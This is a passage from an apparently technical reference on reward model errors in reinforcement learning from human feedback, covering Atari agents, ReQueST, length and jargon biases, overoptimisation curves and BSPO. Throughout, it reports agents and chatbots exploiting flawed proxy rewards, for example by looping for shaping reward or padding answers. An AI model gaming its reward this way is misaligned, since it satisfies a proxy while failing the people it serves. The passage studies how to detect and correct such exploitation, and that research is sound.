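Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. When we add up the discounted errors over a long game, each state's term cancels against the next, leaving only −Φ(starting state). That amount is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change.

This also helps to explain the Atari failures. Small reward errors can be serious when an agent can repeat them. Ignoring discounting, a reward for approaching a key is harmless if the agent loses the same amount by backing away. If it loses less, it gains reward on every round trip. A gain of 0.1 points per 20-step trip adds up to 5 points over 1,000 steps, which would easily outweigh a single point for taking the key.

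Errors that the agent can't control are less dangerous. In the Atari game Seaquest, Michaud and colleagues found that the reward model relied mainly on the score display, which they had left on the screen. When they removed the display, the proxy reward became much noisier, but a policy trained on it still performed reasonably well. The agent may have found nothing consistent to exploit in the noise.

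### Collecting judgements as the agent changes

The correction is to keep collecting judgements during training. An agent that discovers an overvalued behaviour repeats it, so the behaviour starts to appear in the clips that judges compare. They prefer the other clip, and the updated reward model scores the behaviour lower. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. With continued judgements, the game score sometimes dropped while the proxy reward rose, but the drop was temporary.

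This correction doesn't necessarily need more labels. Christiano and colleagues used about the same number in both versions of their experiment, so the improvement came from spreading them over the training run. They estimated that 5,000 human comparisons take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. At the labelling speed that Ibarz and colleagues report, their 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours per game.

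Under this method, a rare exploit can go unnoticed for a long time. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random and asked for fewer comparisons as training went on. Their schedule implies about five pairs per 100,000 steps by the end, so an exploit that took up 1% of play would appear in roughly one judged clip per million steps. They found that choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed was no better than random choice, though it ought to help. In some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, it made performance worse.

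Collecting more judgements also can't correct judges who reward the wrong behaviour. When Ibarz and colleagues used human judges for Pong and Breakout, the judges valued hitting the ball over scoring points, so dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart was sometimes worthwhile. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalized deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive.

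Later research on learning from preferences kept the basic method. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for the field, also updates the reward model during training, and mentions the drawback that the agent has to learn from a changing reward. Christiano and colleagues had chosen their reinforcement learning algorithms partly because those algorithms work well when the reward changes.

### Asking about behaviour before it happens

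People who give feedback during training can judge an action only after the agent has taken it. That is acceptable in a video game, but not for a cooking robot that might use a poisonous ingredient. Leike and colleagues therefore suggested generating hypothetical scenarios for people to judge, but warned that videos of these might omit important details or be incomprehensible.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. They called it ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It works as follows:

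1. Fit a model of the environment to recorded behaviour, so that it can predict what follows from each action.
2. Use this model to construct hypothetical behaviour that would be informative to judge.
3. Ask the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and refit the reward model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the user is satisfied, and only then let the agent act.

In step 2, the algorithm searches for the behaviour that maximises:

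usefulness + λ × log(probability of the behaviour under the environment model)

The higher λ is, the more realistic the behaviour. The algorithm searches separately using four measures of usefulness: disagreement among several reward models, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and difference from the behaviour already labelled. The search for high predicted reward is meant to find overvalued behaviour before the agent does.

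One test shows how a reward model can come to overestimate reward. The agent had to reach a goal region on a square map and avoid a trap. The first labelled examples were neutral positions in the lower left and good positions farther up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated that positions past the goal, even farther up and to the right, were also good. ReQueST's first examples with high predicted reward came from the upper right corner, and the error disappeared once the simulated user labelled them neutral.

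Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with collecting labels on the agent's own behaviour, an approach adapted from Christiano and colleagues. During training, the agent started far from the trap and rarely visited it. The researchers then moved the starting point to the corner near the trap. The ReQueST agent never entered the trap. The agents trained with the other method failed 75% of the time, and their reward models did not identify any unsafe states.

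Reddy and colleagues designed that test so that ordinary training would miss the trap. When the starting point stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than the simpler method, and sometimes did worse. In a car-racing game, it did better even with the same starting conditions, because the other agents rarely drove off the road and so provided few examples of unsafe driving. All the labels came from simulated users, so these tests provide little evidence about how much time people would have to spend labeling.

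The high-reward examples may also matter less than the map suggests. When Reddy and colleagues removed them from the method, performance on the map did not drop, but it did drop when they removed the examples on which the reward models disagreed. In the racing game, the low-reward examples mattered most. Unrealistic examples were essential on the map because they could show the distant trap, but realistic ones worked best in the racing game, where strange images can be hard for people to label.

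In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people. Their agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. They spent another 10 hours watching short generated clips and drawing curves of how the reward should rise and fall. They judged 500 clips of random behaviour, then 200 generated to maximise or minimise the proxy reward.

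The agent collected two apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and the contractors caused most of the remaining falls while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues repeated the process without any recordings of falls, the finished agent was about as safe. The contractors could mark positions near the edge as bad, so the agent didn't need an example of a fall to learn to stay away.

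Rahtz and colleagues still had to write part of the reward by hand. The contractors' curves gave higher reward for being closer to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one forever. To fix this, the researchers added a large bonus for eating the apple. The problem came from the instructions given to the contractors, so better coverage in the training data would not have solved it.

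About 94% of the human time went into the environment model and 6% into judging behaviour. Reddy and colleagues point out that the same environment model can be reused for any number of later tasks, which would spread that time across them. Chatbot developers can avoid most of this work, because they can show a judge an unusual answer without first modelling a physical environment.

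## Reward models that rarely saw a long, bad answer

In the three-option problem, the rare option's score was wrong by chance, and was too low more often than too high. By contrast, a reward model that has learned to reward length, as in Gao and colleagues' example, consistently overvalues long bad answers. This can happen with any amount of data if nearly all the good answers are long and nearly all the bad ones are short.

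### Two features that always occur together

Suppose a reward model has only two features, quality (q) and length (l):

score = a × q + b × l

A good answer has q = 1 and a bad one q = 0. A long answer has l = 1 and a short one l = 0. People care only about quality, and a good answer is worth two points more than a bad one, so the true weights are a = 2 for quality and b = 0 for length.

Every training pair compares a long good answer with a short bad one. The long good answer scores a + b and the short bad one scores 0, so the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Judges prefer the long good answer 88% of the time, so the loss is lowest when a + b = 2. The weights a = 2 and b = 0 achieve this minimum, but so do a = 0 and b = 2, or a = −1 and b = 3.

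The training algorithm determines which of these the developers get. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how fast the loss falls as that weight rises. Here that rate is the same for both weights, so if they start at zero, they stay equal and both end at 1.

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good, long | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, short | 0 | 0 |
| Good, short | 2 | 1 |
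| Bad, long | 0 | 1 |
| Bad, very long (l = 3) | 0 | 3 |

The scores are exactly right for both kinds of answer in the data, so a test on held-out pairs would show no error, and training on more pairs of the same kind would not change the weights. But a long bad answer scores as high as a short good one, and a very long bad answer scores higher than anything in the training data.

The even split depends on the scale of the features. If long answers had l = 3 in the training data, b would grow three times as fast as a, and length would account for 1.8 of the 2 points. Neural networks have no fixed scale like this, but gradient descent tends to fit easy features first, and length is much easier to detect than quality.

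If every pair contained a short good answer and a long bad one, the same process would give length a weight of −1. Something similar may happen in mathematics, where *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions.

Training several reward models and distrusting answers they disagree on may not help, because models that all start at zero would agree on the wrong weights. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that such ensembles reduce reward model exploitation but don't eliminate it, since their members often share systematic errors. A proper confidence width would do better in this example. The comparisons give no information about a − b, so the width for a long bad answer against a short good one would be unlimited.

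### Adding the missing combination

The direct remedy is to add pairs that compare a short good answer with a long bad one. The gap between their scores is a − b, and judges again choose the good answer 88% of the time, so the loss on these pairs is lowest when a − b = 2. The loss on the original pairs is still lowest when a + b = 2, so only the true weights, a = 2 and b = 0, minimize both.

Apart from noise, even a few such pairs determine the right weights. But gradient descent corrects a − b at a speed proportional to their share of the data. This table gives the weights if developers use very small steps and stop when a + b reaches 1.9:

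| Share of pairs with a short good and a long bad answer | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0 |

Early stopping protected the policy from noise in the three-option problem, but here it preserves the error.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) call the missing condition latent positivity, which means that every combination of the features that matter must have some chance of appearing in the data. Their example is answers that are both complete and concise, which are rare because completeness usually takes more words.

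They also tested the effect of correlated features on UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts and answers with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They picked the winner of each pair with a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and following instructions three quarters, so no annotator's taste could affect the result. They then varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in the training pairs.

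| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Even the model trained on uncorrelated scores did worse on the second test, so correlation accounts for only about half of the ten-point gap in the last row. The ordinary test barely reveals the problem, since accuracy on similar pairs falls by less than two points. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

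Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out a general version for any number of features. In the first step of training, each weight moves in proportion to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected answers. A feature that is more common in chosen answers therefore gains weight immediately, even if judges ignore it. For small score differences, the weights settle where:

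Σw = 2μ

Here w is the list of weights, μ is the list of average feature differences, and Σ is the matrix of average products of those differences. An irrelevant feature generally keeps some weight if its average difference isn't zero or if its differences tend to accompany differences in a relevant feature.

Enough data will bring the weight on length to zero, as in the example, if judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model measures quality perfectly, and every combination of length and quality occurs. But real reward models measure quality imperfectly, so length remains a useful clue to which answer the judges chose, and more data of the same kind doesn't change that.

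### Flattery, fluff and fog

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues looked for this problem in four open reward models trained on the same public set of preference pairs. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. They chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

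A language model rewrote an answer to increase one feature, then rewrote the result to reduce that feature again. Comparing the two rewrites separates the effects of the feature from the effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, whereas people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and for jargon and vagueness they disagreed on more than half. A general bias toward jargon would account for disagreement on only about 27% of the jargon pairs, the difference between 47.5% and 20.9%, so the models must also have differed from people on which answers benefited from technical language.

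Bharadwaj and colleagues then used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and rewrote the rejected answer to include it, still labeled as rejected. This supplies the missing combination of a good answer without the feature and a bad answer with it. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

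| Feature | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

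Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, changed little. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. For length, training more than halved the gap between the models' overall rate and people's, but the models' agreement with people on individual pairs barely rose.

The slight increases for structure and sycophancy look like overcorrection. The models had rewarded structure about as much as people preferred it, and sycophancy somewhat less. Training on the flipped pairs can also make a model penalize a feature, because the answer with the feature loses every time instead of 88% of the time. In the two-feature example, a − b then has no upper limit. If a − b reaches 4 while a + b stays at 2, the weight on length becomes −1.

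### Pairs that neither answer deserves to win

To avoid teaching a penalty for an irrelevant feature, Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in that feature, and pick the winner at random. In the two-feature example, a tie between a long and a short good answer has a score gap of b. Each answer is equally likely to win, so the loss is lowest at b = 0, and the tie has no direct effect on the weight for quality.

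They tested this with a language model that chose between hotels. Only price, distance and rating affected the true preference, but irrelevant details such as lobby size and number of employees were correlated with it in the training data. Ordinary training gave 92% accuracy on similar hotels, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer carried any information, and 64% when the correlation was reversed. Training with ties gave 92%, 83% and 87%. The task was artificial, and the researchers knew which details were irrelevant.

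*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives another reason to use ties. Editing an answer to change its quality can also change its style. One of the paper's methods pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. A reward model that credits bullet points then learns not to credit them when the content is irrelevant.

Some ties are much more useful than others. Under the simplifying assumptions in *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), the expected benefit of training on a tie is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. A pair that the model already scores equally has no expected benefit, and a gap of two points has about three times the expected benefit of a gap of one. Developers can therefore score a large pool of ties and train only on those with the biggest gaps.

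### Finding biases without a list

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance, so they could not discover a bias they hadn't thought of. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose explanations for a reward model's choices. Given two answers, the explainer describes behaviours that might account for the difference in score, such as restating the user's question. A second language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. He, Wu and colleagues trained the explainer further on the explanations that passed both tests.

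For one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% of those from GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that wrote the explainer's first training examples. About a quarter of proposals would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random, because a score change of any size counted.

To find biases, He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by an open reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a behaviour only if it passed both edits and the reward model had disagreed with people about the pair. Another language model grouped the results into six biases:

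- padding an answer without adding substance
- polished or prestigious language
- repeating the user's own context
- adding applications that nobody asked about
- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty that make an answer seem credible

The last of these would be easy to leave off a list written in advance, because stating uncertainty is usually a virtue.

They repeated the search for two other reward models and built flipped pairs for each, keeping between 528 and 811 after quality checks. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs and trained a control version of each model on the same total amount of ordinary data. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test whether superficial features mislead a reward model, while JudgeBench tests general ability.

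| Reward model and training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX, ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX, with flipped pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, original | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, with flipped pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
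| Skywork, original | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork, ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork, with flipped pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The control, which used only ordinary data, produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The flipped pairs helped more on JudgeBiasBench, except for the Skywork model, which was already the strongest. For RM-Mistral-7B, the flipped pairs did slightly worse than ordinary data in RewardHackBench's surface and style categories, which seem closest to the six biases.

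Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty to the proxy reward while training a small chatbot. The penalty shortened its answers, but the chatbot also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither change occurred without the penalty. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it to another feature or overcorrected.

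### Missing combinations or real preferences?

A reward model may favour a feature because the training data lack certain combinations, or because the annotators like the feature. New pairs judged by the same people can correct the first problem but would reproduce the second. Flipped pairs would reduce either kind of bias, because developers assign the labels without asking anyone to judge the pairs again, so their success doesn't show which cause was responsible.

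Real preference better explains why reward models favor structure. People chose structured answers in the training data, and the models favored structure about as much as the people who judged the rewritten pairs did. Bu, Huo and colleagues argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that length also legitimately influences preferences, and that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by ignoring this. A correlation between length and score is therefore weak evidence of bias. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), two Skywork models trained to have no length bias still had correlations of 0.27 and 0.30 on one benchmark, but some of the longer answers may have been better.

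Jargon fits the missing-combinations explanation better. People chose it slightly more often than not in the training data, but only 20.9% of the time when it was the main difference between two answers. In the training data, jargon probably accompanied things people wanted, such as expertise. The comparison is imperfect, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited new judges for the jargon pairs (they judged the vagueness pairs themselves), and jargon may be more noticeable when little else differs.

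*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports results for reward models trained on three datasets. In one of them, RLCD, a language model wrote the two answers in each pair under different instructions, such as a request for an unhelpful answer, and those instructions determined the label, with no annotator involved. The reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.67 with length, so a length bias of this size doesn't require annotators who like long answers.

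Singhal and colleagues also balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often for each size of length difference.

| Dataset and source of labels | Correlation with length, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human judges | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Stack, upvotes | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70% → 61.9% |
| RLCD, instructions | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80% → 73.1% |

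On WebGPT, accuracy fell almost to chance, so the reward model had apparently learned little apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation remained, so an imbalance in wins can't be its only cause. Longer answers won only slightly more often than shorter ones in all three original datasets, which makes real data much less extreme than the two-feature example. A reward model that detects quality poorly may rely heavily on length even when the imbalance is small.

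The UltraFeedback experiment separates the two causes most cleanly, because a formula replaced the annotators, but it can't show how much each cause contributes when people judge the answers. Measuring that would require the same people to judge sets of answers with different mixtures of features. Even then, ties and flipped pairs depend on somebody's ability to recognise quality. Commenters on *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a forum post about Moya and colleagues' work, point out that if careful judges share some of the hasty judges' mistakes, ties based on the careful judgements will leave those mistakes in place.

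## Chatbots trained beyond the answers their reward model was fitted on

A reward model that overvalues long or vague answers does little harm while a chatbot rarely writes them, but training the chatbot to raise its score makes them common. Gao and colleagues found in their 2022 gold-model experiments that the gold score rises and then falls along a regular curve. Later researchers tested whether the fall comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

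### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. With the initial gold score set to zero, the average scores fitted these formulas:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (gain − decline × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (gain − decline × log d)

Gain and decline are constants that depend on the reward model. Under the best-of-N formula, the score peaks at d = gain / (2 × decline) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. (The second formula can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

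The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly, from 5.9 at N = 1,000 to 10 at N = 60,000. The researchers chose their best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. If gain were 1 and decline were 0.25, for example, the gold score would peak at about N = 150, and it would take about 24 million draws to lose all of the improvement.

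Results for a single prompt can differ greatly from the average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked the right answer, a sponge, with N = 10. With N = 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With N = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model also wrongly scored higher than the sponge.

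Ordinary noise doesn't easily explain why the average gold score falls. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, the true reward would rise by a fixed fraction of a point for each extra point of proxy reward, and would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore expect that extrapolation error causes most of the fall. But their argument applies only to noise that is equally strong for every answer. In the 1,000-action example, noise concentrated on actions tried once each was enough to cut the true reward from 0.99 to 0.01.

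### How much data buys

The decline constant shrank roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. The size of the policy mattered less, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, more data improved the gold score. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass through 8,000 gave a much higher one, so the benefit came from new comparisons. There was also weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss withstood optimisation equally well. These models shared an architecture and a source of data, so the result doesn't show that test loss would reveal an error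 on rare answers.

The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution:

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit involving M arises because, in this model, nothing is known about an answer that appears in no comparison, so choosing it adds nothing on average. M comparisons include at most 2M answers, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution is typically no more than σ × √(2 log n) above the mean.

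Developers should therefore let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, 1,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 7.6 and a million support about 14.5. This thousandfold increase in data raises the limit on the gain by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold scores.

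The theoretical model treats every unseen answer as average. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, so their scores carry some information about answers nobody compared, but they can also overvalue those answers. Because the theory leaves out both effects, it explains the levelling off of gains better than their reversal.

### Supported and unsupported answers

These curves don't show which answers the reward model gets wrong. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, using tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, one sign of overoptimisation is a policy that repeats rare tokens because they happen to score well, which is a reason to look at individual tokens.

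Dai and colleagues trained their reward model both to score answers and to predict the next token in the answers it was trained on. A token counts as supported if the model gives it a probability above a small cut-off, given the prompt and the text so far. An answer counts as supported only if every token in it is.

They then trained a chatbot with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and collected the answers it wrote during training. They paired each answer with one that the initial policy had written to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy ranked the two in the same order as the gold model. The table shows how often the rankings matched in three runs with different random seeds.

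| Run | Supported answers | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| Second | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| Third | 74.81% | 59.01% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy on supported answers was close to the proxy's accuracy on its test set, so the test results did not reveal the problem with unsupported answers. The share of unsupported answers grew as training went on.

This is good evidence that errors are larger where data are sparse, although the gap varied from 9 to 18 percentage points. It is weaker evidence about the direction of the errors, because a wrong ranking counts the same whether the proxy overvalued or undervalued the new answer. Overvaluation is more likely, because the policy had been learning to raise the proxy score.

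Part of the gap may have other causes. Unsupported answers were more common late in training, when the policy had had more time to find reward model mistakes of every kind. Length could also matter, because longer answers are more likely to be unsupported and reward models often misjudge them for the reasons in the previous section. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, an answer of 100 tokens has a 10% chance of being unsupported and one of 500 tokens has a 39% chance. PPO pushed answers close to the maximum length. Comparing answers of the same length from the same stage of training would control for both causes.

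Support also doesn't fully measure coverage. A long, empty answer made of ordinary sentences could consist entirely of supported tokens, even if the training data had no bad answers of that length.

### Giving unsupported tokens the minimum value

Dai and colleagues built this measure into a training method called behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO). PPO uses a second network, the value model, to estimate the final reward from each unfinished answer. PPO makes a token more likely if the value after it is higher than the average over the tokens the policy might have written instead.

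BSPO changes the value model's training target only after unsupported tokens, replacing the usual target with a fixed minimum below any possible reward. This minimum was −15 in the main experiments.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write either of two tokens next. The supported token leads to answers with a proxy reward of 3, and the unsupported token leads to answers with a proxy reward of 8.

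| | Value after supported token | Value after unsupported token | Average | Advantage of unsupported token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | +2.5 |
| BSPO | 3 | −15 | −6 | −9 |

PPO makes the unsupported token more likely, while BSPO makes it less likely. The proxy reward of 8 has no effect under BSPO, so the size of the overvaluation doesn't matter.

BSPO is an all-or-nothing form of pessimism. Subtracting a confidence width lowers every score, while BSPO doesn't change the scores of supported answers once the policy has stopped writing unsupported tokens. Dai and colleagues proved that, with exact values, each update improves the policy until it reaches the highest proxy reward possible with only supported tokens. Because the proof is about proxy reward, it doesn't cover the proxy's errors on supported answers, and the proxy ranked about a quarter of those answers wrongly.

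The main experiments used a policy with 7 billion parameters, a gold model with 8 billion, and three proxies with between 0.8 and 2.7 billion. With BSPO, the gold score rose throughout training for all three proxies. Most of the other methods tested, including a KL penalty and ensembles of reward models, still overoptimised. The number of unsupported tokens per answer rose sharply when they did, but stayed low under BSPO. Answers under BSPO also settled at a moderate length, although the method has no rule about length.

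A further test used GPT-4o as the judge instead of a gold reward model. The reward model in this test was right on 83% of held-out pairs. The PPO policy beat the initial policy in 50.8% of comparisons after 79 training steps, but in only 46.8% after 158 steps. The BSPO policy beat the initial policy in 57.5% of comparisons after 79 steps and 61.5% after 158.

A language model never predicts a probability of exactly zero, so the developers had to choose a cut-off below which to treat a probability as zero. They used one in 10,000. Cut-offs of one in 100,000 and one in a million worked about as well, but progress was slower at one in 1,000 and at one in 10 million, probably because the higher cut-off excludes ordinary tokens and the lower one lets unfamiliar tokens through. The minimum value mattered much less, with similar results from −10 to −25.

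BSPO also rejects good answers with unusual wording, as any pessimistic method would. Dai and colleagues mention a harder problem, that a prompt unlike any in the reward data may have no supported answer.

### Why more of the old data doesn't help

BSPO keeps the policy close to the reward model's data. The opposite approach is to refit the reward model to the answers that the policy now writes, which requires new labels each time. The Atari experiments did this with fresh human judgements, and Gao and colleagues estimated the gain for language models. Their formula predicts that refitting the reward model k times during a run raises the final gold score by decline × d × log k, if the two constants stay the same.

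In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) refit the reward model without new labels. They assume the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true reward exactly. Fitting it then gives the best approximation for the answers in the data, which usually isn't the best one for other answers.

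An invented example shows why unlimited data doesn't solve this. Suppose the true reward is 4x − x², where x is an answer's length in hundreds of words, so the ideal length is 200 words. The reward model can learn only a straight line, score = slope × x. If every comparison is between answers of 50 and 150 words, the longer one is worth two points more, so the fitted slope is +2. Training then moves the policy to answers of 250 and 350 words, where the longer one is worth two points less, so the correct slope is −2. More comparisons of short answers only bring the estimate closer to +2.

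Importance weighting can correct the slope if the old data contain some long answers. Each comparison's loss is multiplied by:

weight = (new ÷ old probability of the chosen answer) × (new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)

The old probabilities come from the policy that wrote the answers, and the new ones come from the current policy. On average, the weighted loss over old comparisons equals the ordinary loss over comparisons of new answers.

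Suppose 1% of the old comparisons were between the two long answers, and such pairs would make up 90% of comparisons for the new policy. Each long-answer comparison then gets a weight of 90, and each short-answer comparison gets about 0.1. This weighting changes the fitted slope from +1.9 to −1.4, so the reward model now correctly scores the 250-word answer above the 350-word one.

The correction still needs some long pairs in the data, because otherwise there would be nothing to reweight. In the example, the 100 long pairs among 10,000 comparisons carry 90% of the weight, so the estimate is about as noisy as one from 120 equally weighted pairs. Ackermann and colleagues proved an upper bound on the corrected model's error. The bound shrinks as the data grow but is proportional to the largest weight, which is the coverage ratio from the start of this reference, applied to both answers in a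 pair.

Their full method trains the policy on 100,000 answers, refits the reward model on the original comparisons with new weights, and repeats. The table shows how often the policy's answer after three rounds beat the dataset's reference answer, according to a gold model.

| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
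| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for the chatbot task. Only the first row averages several runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points. In a separate test with a small OpenAI model as the judge, the correction raised the win rate for summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%. In the only case with reported timings, the correction made training take about 19% longer.

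It isn't clear that the weights produced these gains. An answer's probability is a product over all its tokens, so the original weights vary enormously. To reduce this variation, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007. The theory describes the original weights, and the flattened ones barely change the loss.

The method also moves the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy after each round. In a single-run comparison on summaries, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time, training with only the new reference point won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The new reference point alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Refitting the reward model with equal weights would show how much of the rest comes from the weighting.

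The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a small artificial task with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward model, where the researchers used the weights without flattening them. On this task, ordinary training stopped improving early, while the corrected version came close to the best policy after three rounds.

### Distance from the reference model is not coverage

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a policy near the reward model's data, but it helped little in the 2022 experiments. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty therefore had the same effect as ending training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

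KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how far an answer is from the reward model's data, because it adds up small changes as well as large ones. Suppose a policy always chooses 100 ordinary tokens in an answer, each of which had a probability of 50% under the reference model. This adds 100 × log 2, or about 69, to the KL divergence, even though the reward model's data may cover every token well. Another policy makes just one change, inserting a token that the reference model would write there once in 10,000 times. This adds only 9.2, but the answer is now outside the reward model's data. A penalty strict enough to prevent the inserted token would also prevent the 100 ordinary choices.

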